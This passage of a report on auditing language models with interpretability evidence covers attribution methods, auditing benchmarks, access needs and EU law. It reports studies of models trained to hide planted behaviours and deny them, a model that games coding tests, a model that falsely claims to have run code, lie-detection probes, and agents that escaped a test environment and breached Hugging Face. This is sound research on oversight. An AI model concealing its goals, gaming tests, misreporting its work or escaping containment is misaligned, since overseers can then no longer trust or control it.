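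| Parts of the circuit | Share of a prompt's top parts that are in the task's circuit | Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent but not specific, while circuits made of neurons were specific but not consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A second analyst would probably confirm that one of these layers matters for a refusal, but that layer might matter just as much for addition. An auditor can check for this by ablating the same component on unrelated tasks.

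Claims that a particular group of neurons is responsible remain fragile even when the group is small. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" Copying the values of 12 neurons from the first step ("which country?") made Qwen3-1.7B answer "France" instead of "Paris". Across three small models, the same kind of change shifted the preferred answer in 28 of 32 model-question pairs. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer.

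A developer who attributes a refusal to a particular head could make the claim easier to check by stating the head, the prompts, the replacement value and the measured change in the logit difference. A second analyst could then repeat the test. If the developer instead calls the head "the refusal mechanism", the second analyst may find another set of heads that passes the same test.

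## Does internal evidence lead auditors to better findings?

Even an accurate, repeatable attribution helps an audit only if the auditor reaches more correct conclusions with it than without it. It might not help, because the auditor could have learned the same thing by questioning the model or could misread the evidence. Researchers test whether internal evidence helps by giving an auditor cases with known answers and comparing its findings with and without access to the model's internals. The auditor is nearly always another language model, since a person who has learned the answer to a case can't attempt it again.

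### Searching for planted behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess to it, half by having them imitate evasive answers and the rest by a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

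An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts at each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

The agent could always chat with the model. Black-box tools gave it other ways to draw out text, such as dictating the first words of the model's reply, making the model write the user's next message, or making it continue raw text outside the chat format. White-box tools read or changed the model's activations. They included:

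- feature labels from sparse autoencoders
- the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- two kinds of steering, which adds a fixed vector to the residual stream

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
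| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Dictating the first words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts and returned all the replies. Without it, the three black-box tools did no better than chat alone.

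White-box tools clearly helped on only one of the four groups of models. On models that had learned from documents and then from evasive answers, the five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and then from evasive answers, success stayed near 34%. On the two groups with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 and 3.8 points. These figures imply almost no change on average. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, and the other four tools averaged roughly 3 points higher than chat alone.

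The scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so nine wrong guesses and one right one count as a success. In an external audit, reporting nine faults that didn't exist alongside a real one would be a serious problem.

### Why a useful signal may not help

A tool can provide the right information without improving the agent's findings, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One of their models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder revealed features closely related to this cheating, which represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

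Sometimes the agent did connect the internal evidence to the model's behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the version trained on documents and evasive answers, the agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Feature labels about governance and regulation led it to ask about AI policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16 runs. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools that used a helper, so it didn't need the model's internals to find the behaviour.

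Agents also neglected tools or were misled by them. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation without a helper, the agent never used it. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. A list of attention heads with large direct effects would probably be harder to use than any of these outputs, because it doesn't describe a behaviour.

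A poor result can also come from the way researchers built a tool. The honesty steering in AuditBench added the same vector at every token. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered only the tokens whose activations fell on the dishonest side of a boundary. Their version doubled the rate at which hidden behaviours came to light on AuditBench. An auditor therefore shouldn't dismiss steering because one version made results worse. However, making a model confess doesn't show which components produced the behaviour.

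### Evidence from the wrong case

Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, examined how an auditor uses internal evidence. The auditor, a small language model called Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote reports on 60 passages from laws and other documents about AI governance, identifying the issues in each passage and citing evidence for its findings. Yoo varied the evidence in ten ways, which produced 600 reports.

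In the baseline condition, the auditor received notes and key sentences drawn from the passage. In a second condition, it instead received internal evidence from Gemma 2 2B, a second small model, on the same passage. This evidence combined feature labels, logit lens readouts, steering results and descriptions of activations. In a hybrid condition, the auditor received the notes and key sentences along with the internal evidence. In a shuffled control, it received internal evidence in the usual format but from a different passage, and wasn't told about the swap. The auditor had the correct passage in every condition.

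Internal evidence raised the average number of citations per report from 3.87 to 10.13, but the auditor cited the shuffled evidence almost as often, 9.65 times per report. Human reviewers then scored the reports in these four conditions from 1 to 5. Higher scores are better, except for misuse of evidence, where lower scores are better.

| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
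|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

With internal evidence, the auditor's conclusions stayed about as correct as before, but the auditor tied them less closely to the text. Supplying both kinds of evidence restored that connection and made the reports slightly more useful. Yoo cautions that the combined evidence also contained many more items, about 23 compared with three in the baseline, so the experiment can't isolate why the reports improved.

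In 39 of the shuffled control's 60 reports, the reviewers rated both correctness and misuse at 4 or more. The auditor had evidently worked out the answer from the passage and then cited irrelevant evidence to support it. Only three of those 39 reports warned that the evidence might be weak. Checking the conclusions alone would miss this problem, so an external auditor has good reason to ask for a wrong-case control whenever a developer's report relies on internal evidence.

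Yoo also patched Gemma's residual stream to find which layers and token positions affected its answers about whether a text obliges or permits something. The clearest effects were at the last token in layers 7 and 8, and they disappeared when the prompt was framed differently. The auditor never saw these results. It relied on the more readable material, citing 93% of the feature labels it had.

Internal evidence had little chance to improve correctness in this experiment, because the passage already contained the answer and Gemma's activations have no bearing on what a law requires. Checking a developer's claim that certain heads produced a refusal would require evidence about the model's internals, which no passage of text can replace. The result is good evidence that a small language model will misuse irrelevant material, but weak evidence about whether internal access helps to verify mechanisms.

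### Predicting behaviour that nobody planted

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to behaviours that arose without deliberate training. Its system collected surprising responses, mostly to real user prompts, and edited the prompts to find out what caused the responses.

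For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers, whose parameters were called "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently misled the model.

The team used such experiments to write claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and false if it changed the rate by no more than 15. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It then repeated the task with up to five calls to one of three tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words.

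None of the tools helped the predictor rank true claims above false ones, as measured by a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools changed this score by −0.005, −0.005 and −0.012, all statistically indistinguishable from zero. Results were similar for a second target model, and when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, so a weak auditor doesn't seem to explain them.

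The outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that mattered and the resulting behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly described the cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits changed the behaviour. The tools sometimes improved the predictor's answer, but they worsened it about as often.

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such tools suggest causes that an auditor wouldn't think of. They took four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a strange behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, both models named the published cause within three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The sample is small, but it suggests that an auditor often needs more help choosing between explanations than thinking of them.

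The team excluded steering and patching because a predictor that could intervene on the model could nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict. Direct logit attribution only reads the model, so their rules would have allowed it, but they didn't test it. They suggest that activations alone may not contain enough information about causes, and that auditors may need access to weights or circuits.

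### The closest test of attribution

In *Pando* (2026), Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues tested attribution more directly. They trained 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions from ten named fields, such as the year and colour of a car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, tried to work out the rule and predicted the model's decisions on 90 new inputs.

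They also controlled what each model would reveal about itself. They trained some models to explain their true rule and others to give a false explanation, and gave the rest no training in explanation. Without this control, a white-box tool might seem valuable only because nobody had asked the model the right question.

| Information beyond the ten decisions | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
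|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Simple gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Attribution graphs | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching, which builds on relevance propagation, gave the best predictions of the model's decisions, except when the model explained itself truthfully. Asking the model worked better then. Relevance patching also helped the agent identify the fields in the rule. For models without trained explanations, it raised the agent's score from 61.6% to 78.4% on a measure that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. With three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching's advantage in predicting decisions grew to about 10 points.

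Both successful methods scored input fields rather than internal components. Whether a field was part of the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores and 19% of the variation in gradient scores. It accounted for at most about 2% for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder methods, whose outputs mostly reflected which fields were present, whether or not the model used them.

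Attribution graphs score internal features, so they are the closest these studies come to testing component attribution. They gave the agent no reliable advantage, possibly because the transcoders came from a public set built for the original Gemma, not for the versions with the new rules. None of these studies tested whether direct logit attribution scores or the effects of ablating individual heads improve an auditor's findings.

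The task resembles an audit of the lender's model, whose inputs also include named facts about a person. But the agent in *Pando* couldn't choose its own examples. An auditor of the lender could change the applicant's sex, keep everything else the same, and see whether the recommendation changed, without looking inside the model. Component scores would be more useful for finding out how the applicant's sex affects the recommendation.

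### Real models and human auditors

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find using internal evidence. Researchers often install them by training a model intensively on one narrow subject, which can leave traces of that subject in its activations even on unrelated prompts. A naturally occurring behaviour may instead depend on an ordinary detail of the prompt, like the parameter names that misled Gemma.

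In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the method of planting a behaviour in a model strongly affects how easily tools can detect it. A "model organism" here is a model trained to show a behaviour that researchers want to study. They planted three harmless behaviours in models of about a billion parameters, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still identified the behaviour much more often in some models than in others.

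They then trained fresh models on responses written by the altered ones. The fresh models showed the behaviours about as often as the altered ones, but average accuracy fell from 41.1% to 16.3%. A tool's success on one set of planted behaviours is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a deployed model.

The training can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the *Pando* models with a method that damaged their general abilities less. The logit lens improved more on the models that recovered more of those abilities, so part of its failure in *Pando* may be due to how the test models were trained.

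Their own experiment is closer to the lender's case. They planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models and used a language model to audit 163 of them. Feature labels, honesty steering and a variant of the logit lens improved the auditor's findings on race. On age, honesty steering lowered the auditor's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale, so a tool that helps an auditor find one kind of discrimination may make another harder to find.

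Other forms of internal access may work better on natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour should be easier to train to show it than one that doesn't. Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% as much of this behaviour as training all of them. The figure was zero for two behaviours that an earlier search of the model had not found. The method tests for a behaviour the auditor already suspects, and it doesn't identify the components responsible. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

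There is much less evidence about human auditors. Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate it without knowing how it had been trained. The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data, and could use techniques such as sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. Three teams found the objective, which shows that people can succeed at such an audit. But four teams with different members and access are too few to measure what any one tool contributed.

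Qwen 2.5 7B cited irrelevant evidence without question. Human experts might notice that the evidence is irrelevant, or they might trust a readable label too much, as the model did. Yoo didn't test whether the shuffled evidence would fool people. A direct test would give comparable groups of human auditors the same claim about a model. One group would also get the correct attribution scores, another would get scores from a different case, and a third would get no scores.

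## What access and evidence does an external auditor need?

Most experiments so far used open models, whose weights anyone can read and change. An external auditor of a commercial model often gets less access. What the auditor can check depends on whether they can read the model's internals, change them during a run, or see only results the developer has calculated.

### What each method requires

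| Method | What the auditor has to read | What the auditor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the input | The model's replies | Send prompts |
| Direct logit attribution | Each component's output at the last token, the final normalisation scale, the learned gain, and the unembedding vectors of the candidate tokens | Record one ordinary run |
| Direct effect | The same, plus the replacement outputs | Recompute the final normalisation, without rerunning the model |
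| Attribution patching | Component outputs on two prompts | Compute gradients with one backward pass |
| Attribution graph | Weights, activations, attention patterns and normalisation scales | Compute gradients, and either train transcoders or get them from the developer |
| Ablation or patching | Component outputs on the prompts that supply the replacement | Overwrite an output during a run and let the rest of the model react |

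An auditor can calculate direct effects without access to most of a model's weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. Together with the embedding, they produce 1,057 vectors of 4,096 numbers each at the last token, or less than 9 megabytes per prompt. A developer could share these vectors, the learned gain and two unembedding vectors while keeping the rest of the weights secret. The auditor could then calculate the direct logit attribution and the direct effect of any set of heads.

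Ablation requires more access than a recorded run, because an auditor can't tell from the recording how later components would react to a change. The auditor has to run the model or have the developer run it for them. Attribution graphs require the most access, because someone has to train the transcoders.

### When the developer runs the analysis

If the developer keeps the model and sends only results, the auditor can still check that the terms add up to the output and that the direct effects follow from the stored vectors. These checks don't show that the vectors came from the model. Moving 0.5 logits from one head to another leaves the total unchanged, so anyone who knows the output can invent terms that add up to it.

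It is harder for a developer to invent results if the auditor chooses the tests. The developer names the attention heads and submits the code before the auditor picks the prompts, the replacement values and the random heads for comparison. The auditor also repeats a few requests, mixed in with the others, to check that the results match. To fake the results, the developer would have to keep a large set of false numbers consistent, which takes more work than running the code.

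In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested whether an auditor can detect a related kind of cheating, in which the developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers and swapped some responses for ones with the opposite verdict but similar confidence. They then trained a detector to find the swaps and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

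A detector given only the classifier's verdict scored about 0.5, however much data it had. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the result by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, and the first hidden layer by another 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first layer helps because it keeps information about the input that later layers lose. An auditor who receives activations from a developer should therefore ask for early layers as well as the final ones. But these were tiny classifiers with five input numbers, and even with full access the average score was only about 0.7.

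### Is the tested model the deployed one?

A correct analysis may not apply to the deployed system if the developer ran the analysis on a different version of the model. One safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the weights file that changes if anyone alters a single number in it. The developer commits to the hash before the audit, and the auditor recalculates it from the file under test. A match shows that nobody swapped the file during the audit, but not that the public service uses that file.

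To check that the service runs the model in the file, the auditor can send the same prompts to both and compare the next-token log-probabilities. These should match except for small numerical differences between machines. If the service returns only text, the auditor must compare how often each reply occurs. Suppose the tested copy refuses a request 88% of the time and the deployed model refuses it 82% of the time. The auditor would need about 260 replies from the service for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

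Matching replies still don't prove that the internals match. The copies of GPT-2 without LayerNorm predicted text nearly as well as the originals, but attribution scores for the two could differ. A developer could also deploy a version whose replies differ only on prompts the auditor never sends. Some processors can sign a record of the software and files they have loaded. This would tie the fingerprint to the live service more directly, as long as the auditor trusts the hardware and can see the record for every server.

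The auditor also has to find out how the service runs the model, since it may add hidden instructions to the prompt, store the weights at lower precision, or block requests with a separate filter. If the filter blocked a request, the refusal didn't come from any of the model's attention heads. The auditor has to check again whenever the model or the system around it is updated.

### Open models as stand-ins

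An auditor without access to a closed model might analyse an open one instead and hope the result carries over. Chlenski and colleagues tested this in their experiment on deleting sentences from yes-or-no reading questions. They compared 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and measured how much of the variation in one model's results another's could explain.

| What they compared | Variation explained (median pair of models) |
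|---|---|
| Preference for one answer over the other | 71.8% |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 45.1% |
| Effect of deleting a single word | 16.8% |

Models that agreed on the answer often disagreed about which parts of the text mattered. Some of the agreement on answers came from both models being right. Among questions whose correct answer was "true", one model's preferences explained 49.8% of the variation in another's, not much more than the 42.8% for sentence deletions.

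Similar internals were not a reliable guide to another model's behavior either. The open models attended to nearly the same sentences, with attention in one explaining 90.4% of the variation in attention in another. But attention in one model explained only about 0.2% of the variation in how deletions affected another. An auditor who could look inside the open model would find the attention patterns reassuringly stable, but would learn almost nothing from them about what drives the closed model's answers.

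Qwen 2.5-14B, the open model that best matched GPT-4o, was a more reliable stand-in on some prompts than on others. On the roughly one third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the other prompts, it did so only 47% of the time. An auditor can tell which group a prompt belongs to from the open model alone, and can therefore use this distinction to filter claims about the input.

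Studying an open model doesn't help an auditor verify claims about attention heads in a closed one. A head in Qwen has no known counterpart in GPT-4o, and Chlenski and colleagues note that deleting text may not be an appropriate test of claims about circuits. Their comparison also needs log-probabilities from the closed model, so it excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families. An open model can suggest what kind of mechanism to look for, but the auditor can't use it to verify which components of a closed model produced an output.

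### Can data or compute replace access?

Developers often resist giving auditors access to protect trade secrets, so it would be useful to know whether more queries or more computing power can make up for limited access. Goyal and colleagues varied access, queries and computing power in three kinds of audit. For each, they trained a probe, here a small neural network that does the auditor's job using the information it receives.

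To assess fairness, the probe estimated the difference in a classifier's average predictions between two groups. Given a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the outputs already contain the information needed to estimate this difference. By contrast, no amount of data helped a probe detect swapped responses when it saw only the verdicts.

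Lie detection, in which probes judged whether replies from four large open models were lies, fell in between. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The hidden layer closest to the output provided nearly all the benefit of access, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. But on kinds of lies absent from the probes' training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds more access lowered the score.

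None of this work tested component attribution, and the trade probably doesn't extend to it. Two models can give the same replies to every prompt and compute them with different heads, so no number of queries can show which heads produced the replies. In the lender's case, data can show whether the applicant's sex changes the recommendation, but finding out whether a component tracks the applicant's sex requires access to the internals.

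Time and scope also limit what auditors can test. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation conducted after OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and answered seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Under those terms, the researchers could not have tested a claim about which components caused the behaviour.

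### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended text is in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

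Annex IV requires the developer's technical documentation to include "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", "the relevance of the different parameters", and signed and dated test reports. A developer could probably satisfy the requirement about parameters without attributing any output to a component, because it appears in a list of design choices, next to what the system is designed to optimise for, and the annex names no method for measuring relevance. The 2026 amendments don't appear to have changed this wording, but they let small and medium-sized firms, and somewhat larger ones, supply the information in a simplified form (Council of the European Union, 2026).

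Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people significantly affected by a decision that a high-risk system contributed to the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and "the main elements of the decision taken". A rejected loan applicant would expect to hear about income or debts, and a list of attention heads would be neither clear nor meaningful to them. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, which may not have access to the weights. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so its force before then is uncertain.

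The strongest right of access is in Annex VII, which covers assessment by a notified body. The body can examine the trained model and its "relevant parameters", but only on a reasoned request and after "all other reasonable means to verify conformity have been exhausted". It can also run its own tests if the developer's are inadequate. These rights would be enough for ablation. However, among the listed high-risk uses, this route currently covers only biometric systems, as the Council's text explains, so the developer of a credit model assesses its own compliance.

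For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate the models. Access could include activations and interventions, but the article doesn't require them. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models asks signatories to give evaluators adequate access, but it doesn't prescribe component attribution, and the Council's text describes such codes as having limited legal effect.

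US rules require less. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which Goyal and colleagues describe as narrowly defined around death, injury and catastrophic risk. The breach at Hugging Face did not trigger this reporting requirement. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required third parties to make safety determinations, but the governor vetoed it. Federal credit law entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, but a lender can comply by giving a reason such as excessive debt.

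No provision described here demands component-level evidence. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, regard this as a problem for claims that a model has no hidden objective, but not for claims about bias and robustness, for which they consider behavioural tests sufficient. Behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective because a model that hides one during testing can behave exactly like a model without one. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks and found that independent verifiers often lack the access needed to check the claims, though their ratings involve a good deal of judgement.

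One proposal is to add internal evidence to the voluntary access that some developers already give before release. This evidence would include activation patching, simple classifiers trained on activations, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Its proponents accept that interpretability isn't mature enough to be sufficient on its own. For an auditor working under contract, the contract matters more than the laws on access, so it has to include, from the start, the right to intervene on the model.

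### Proposed standards for the evidence

*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) proposes that researchers disclose their identification assumptions, meaning the conditions under which a result supports one causal conclusion rather than another. For example, someone who patches a head and sees the output change assumes that the patch didn't activate a dormant route through the model. The backup name movers in GPT-2 small break that assumption. Under the proposal, researchers would state whether their claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, and explain how the conclusion changes if those assumptions fail. They would also test at least one assumption or say what finding would count against it.

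Lin and Liu audited ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed them in part. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without explaining why it would, and three more did so to some extent. Lin and Liu picked the papers to illustrate their point, and a single coder rated them. Some ratings also look harsh. For example, the audit records no test that could have counted against the circuit of Wang and colleagues, but that team searched for cases where the circuit failed and found some.

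In a second audit, two coders found no such section in any of 30 papers. But they read only abstracts and basic details, which wouldn't show a section in the main text, so their finding adds little evidence. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, and an auditor can ask a developer for the same disclosures.

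Lan and colleagues put more weight on review than on disclosure. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts and objections at any time, and turn the checks that prove useful into guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn readers when one fails. They cite GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of medical evidence, as a precedent, and suggest giving claims estimated probabilities that people would then verify. The platform doesn't exist yet and would depend on researchers taking part. Auditors can already apply its likely guidelines, such as running the method on a randomised model to confirm that it finds nothing there.

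Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion I5 — Confound Control*, part of an online set of validity criteria, calls for analysts to compare mean ablation with zeroing and resampling, and counts a result from a single method as only a partial pass. This comparison is a useful minimum, but under the criterion the methods should also do similar damage. In GPT-2 small they often don't, even for components that clearly matter, so an auditor should investigate a disagreement rather than reject the claim because of it.

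Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, offer a ten-item checklist for reporting how scores that divide a prediction among its input features were produced. Researchers using it state choices such as what a feature's absence means and what reference they compared the input with. Sarpong and Commey don't cover internal components, but attributing an output to those components involves the same choices. The replacement value in an ablation is a reference, and the rule for dividing a neuron's output among its inputs determines how much credit each input gets.

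These standards complement each other. A checklist makes the calculation repeatable, a validity criterion tests it for one known fault, and disclosure shows how the developer got from the result to the claim. Of these standards, only outside review doesn't rely on the developer to find its own mistakes.

### An evidence file for one claim

Suppose a language model reads loan applications and answers "reject" or "approve". It rejects one, and the developer claims that five attention heads produced the rejection. The table lists what a full evidence file would contain, and the invented numbers after it show how the auditor would use each item.

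| Item in the file | Weakness it guards against |
|---|---|
| Exact output, model version and heads, fixed in advance | Changing the claim to fit the results |
| List of everything frozen | Presenting a frozen score as the effect of removal |
| Check that the terms sum to the output | Missing components and miscalculation |
| Direct effect with the normalisation recomputed | Error from the frozen scale |
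| Ablation with two replacement values | A result that depends on one arbitrary replacement |
| Tests on the whole set and its backups | Self-repair, and heads that add nothing to the set |
| Random heads from the same layers | Damage that any ablation would cause |
| Fresh prompts chosen by the auditor | Favourable examples picked by the developer |
| A planted mechanism | A procedure that can't find a real mechanism |
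| Independent rerun | Coding errors and undocumented settings |

The file starts with the claim, which must be specific before anyone can judge the evidence for it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a different kind of audit. Here the output is the logit for "reject" minus the logit for "approve" at the last token, and it equals 2.00. The file identifies the weights by their fingerprint and the heads by layer and number. It also lists results that would refute the claim, such as an effect no larger than that of random heads.

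The developer reports direct logit attribution with only the final normalisation scale frozen, at 5.0. The five heads score 1.50, the other heads 0.90, the MLP layers −0.50 and the embedding 0.10. The scores add up to 2.00, so nothing is missing. So far, the file shows only what the five heads wrote, which isn't enough to conclude that they supplied 75% of the rejection.

To measure the direct effect, the auditor replaces the heads' outputs with their averages over an equal mix of approved and rejected applications. Before normalisation, the heads contributed 7.5 of a total of 10. Their averages contribute only 1.5, so the total falls to 4.0. Suppose the normalisation scale also falls to 4.0. The output and the direct effect are then both 1.00. The direct effect differs from the frozen score by 0.50, of which 0.30 arises because the averages also push the output towards rejection and 0.20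 because the scale shrank.

The auditor then makes the same replacement during the run and lets later components recompute their outputs. The model's output falls to 1.40, a total effect of 0.60, so the later components offset a net 0.40. Resampling the heads' outputs from random applications gives an average effect of 0.75. Both replacement values show the heads pushing the output towards rejection by roughly similar amounts. However, the output does not fall below zero in either case, so the model would still reject the application without these heads' usual contribution.

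Tests on the set show why. After ablating the five heads, the auditor searches for others whose effects have grown and finds three. Ablating all eight brings the output to −0.20, which now favors approval. Lan and colleagues also recommend checking that every member of a set is needed. Ablating four of the original five heads has an effect of 0.59, compared with 0.60 for all five, so the remaining head doesn't belong in the claim. To test sufficiency, the auditor copies the five heads' outputs into a run on a matching application with a higher income, which the model approves. The output rises from −1.80 to −0.60, which is still an approval.

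Next, the auditor ablates 200 random sets of five heads, drawn from the same layers as the named heads and with outputs of similar size. Their average effect is 0.08 and the largest is 0.31, well below the 0.60 from ablating the named heads, so the named heads matter more than similar heads chosen at random.

The auditor then writes 200 new applications that the model rejects, without showing them to the developer beforehand. The average effect of ablating the heads is 0.42, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.35 to 0.49. The heads also affect the model's decisions on these applications, but less than in the original case, perhaps because the developer chose a favourable example. Ablating the heads on an unrelated task, such as summarising a letter, would show whether they are specific to loan decisions.

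The planted mechanism tests the attribution procedure, not the claim about the real model. The auditor picks two attention heads in a copy of the model, and the developer trains only those heads to make the model reject any application whose reference number ends in 7. Since nothing else changed, the new behaviour must start in those heads, although later components may carry it to the output. An analyst who doesn't know which heads changed then runs the whole procedure. If the analyst can't find them, the procedure may have missed important heads in the real model too. Finding them is weaker evidence that the procedure works on the real model, because planted behaviours can be easier to find than natural ones.

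Finally, a second analyst repeats the tests from the written specification, using new code. The results should match except for differences due to rounding and sampling. A third analyst could choose their own defensible settings to see whether the conclusion would also pass Mahale's test for filing a statement. If another language model helps write the audit report, the auditor can check whether its reasoning depends on the right file by also giving it evidence from a different application.

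The file supports a narrower claim than the developer's, that four named heads raised the preference for rejection on this application by about 0.6 logits relative to their average output, and that three other heads could partly replace them. The four heads weren't necessary for the rejection, because the model would have rejected the application without their usual contribution, and they weren't sufficient to make it reject a similar one.
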